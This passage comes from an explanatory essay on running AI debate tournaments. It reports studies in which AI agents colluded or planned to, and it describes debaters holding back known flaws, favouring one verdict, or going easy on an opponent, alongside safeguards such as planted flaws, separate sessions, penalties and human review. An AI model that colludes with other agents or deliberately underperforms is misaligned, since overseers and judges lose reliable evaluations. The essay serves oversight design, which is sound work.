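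The two measures also detect different things, so an auditor who used only one would miss some cases and misread others. Two agents that privately agree not to duplicate each other's work may do better than the rest of the team without writing anything improper. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the benefit of extra communication. Other agents wrote messages planning to collude but then often acted normally, which the study calls "collusion on paper".

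The percentages do not apply to debate. The agents were supposed to cooperate, most teams consisted of copies of one model, and the researchers knew which two agents to watch. A debate also has no known best result from which to calculate regret.

An organiser who plants flaws in a memo knows what a diligent attacker could have raised, so she can measure how far each attacker falls short. Suppose an attacker finds eight of ten planted flaws when working alone, raises about six against most opponents, and raises only two against one opponent. That drop deserves an investigation for possible collusion, even if the debate looks fierce in the transcript.

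In the hospital task, pairs achieved their aims more reliably when one of them controlled the shared resources. The judge has a similar position in a debate, so the organiser should take the most care in choosing the judge.

### Safeguards for a tournament

Using different model families for the debaters and the judge is a sensible first step. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) found that groups mixing two models coordinated less, on average, than groups of copies of a single model. Mixing families also limits favouritism if the panel of judges is balanced. It does not remove errors that the models share, and it would not help with the licensing motion if models from every developer preferred the same verdict.

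Each debate should also run in a separate session, with no memory of earlier ones and no contact between the debaters outside the transcript. Debaters that can't remember each other have less reason to return a favour. This is easy to do, but it doesn't stop copies of the same model from independently making the same choice.

Published transcripts let outsiders look for patterns across many debates, such as an attacker that is always gentle with one opponent, but they can't show what a debater knew and left out. The transcripts may also end up in later models' training data, so the organiser should not reuse a memo, or its planted flaws, after publishing the debate.

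Planted flaws are the strongest of these safeguards because they test what a debater does, without anyone having to guess its motives. The organiser should first check that each attacker can find the flaws when working alone. On the licensing motion, the defender is the one that might hold back, so the organiser should also plant strong evidence for the motion in the documents and see whether the defender uses it.

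Irving and colleagues suggested instructing the judge to punish misleading behaviour that the other debater exposes, even if exposing it does not settle the question. A tournament could similarly take a point from any debater that leaves out a planted item it is known to recognise. In the payoff table, this would turn the gain of 0.6 from holding back together into a loss of 0.4. The penalty would not deter a debater that cared much more about the verdict than about points.

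Finally, people should read the debates in which the two sides never really disagreed. Staff could select debates in which the attacker conceded the main point early or raised unusually few planted flaws, plus a few at random. They should expect most of these to involve no collusion. If the attacker conceded the point about the teacher shortage, for example, staff can ask the same model in a new session what is wrong with the memo's hiring plan. If it still finds nothing, it probably has a blind spot, and someone who knows about teacher recruitment should review that part of the memo.

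For a motion about regulating AI, the organiser should have people write at least one case for each side and judge the debate. This would cost more than an automated debate, but few motions need it.
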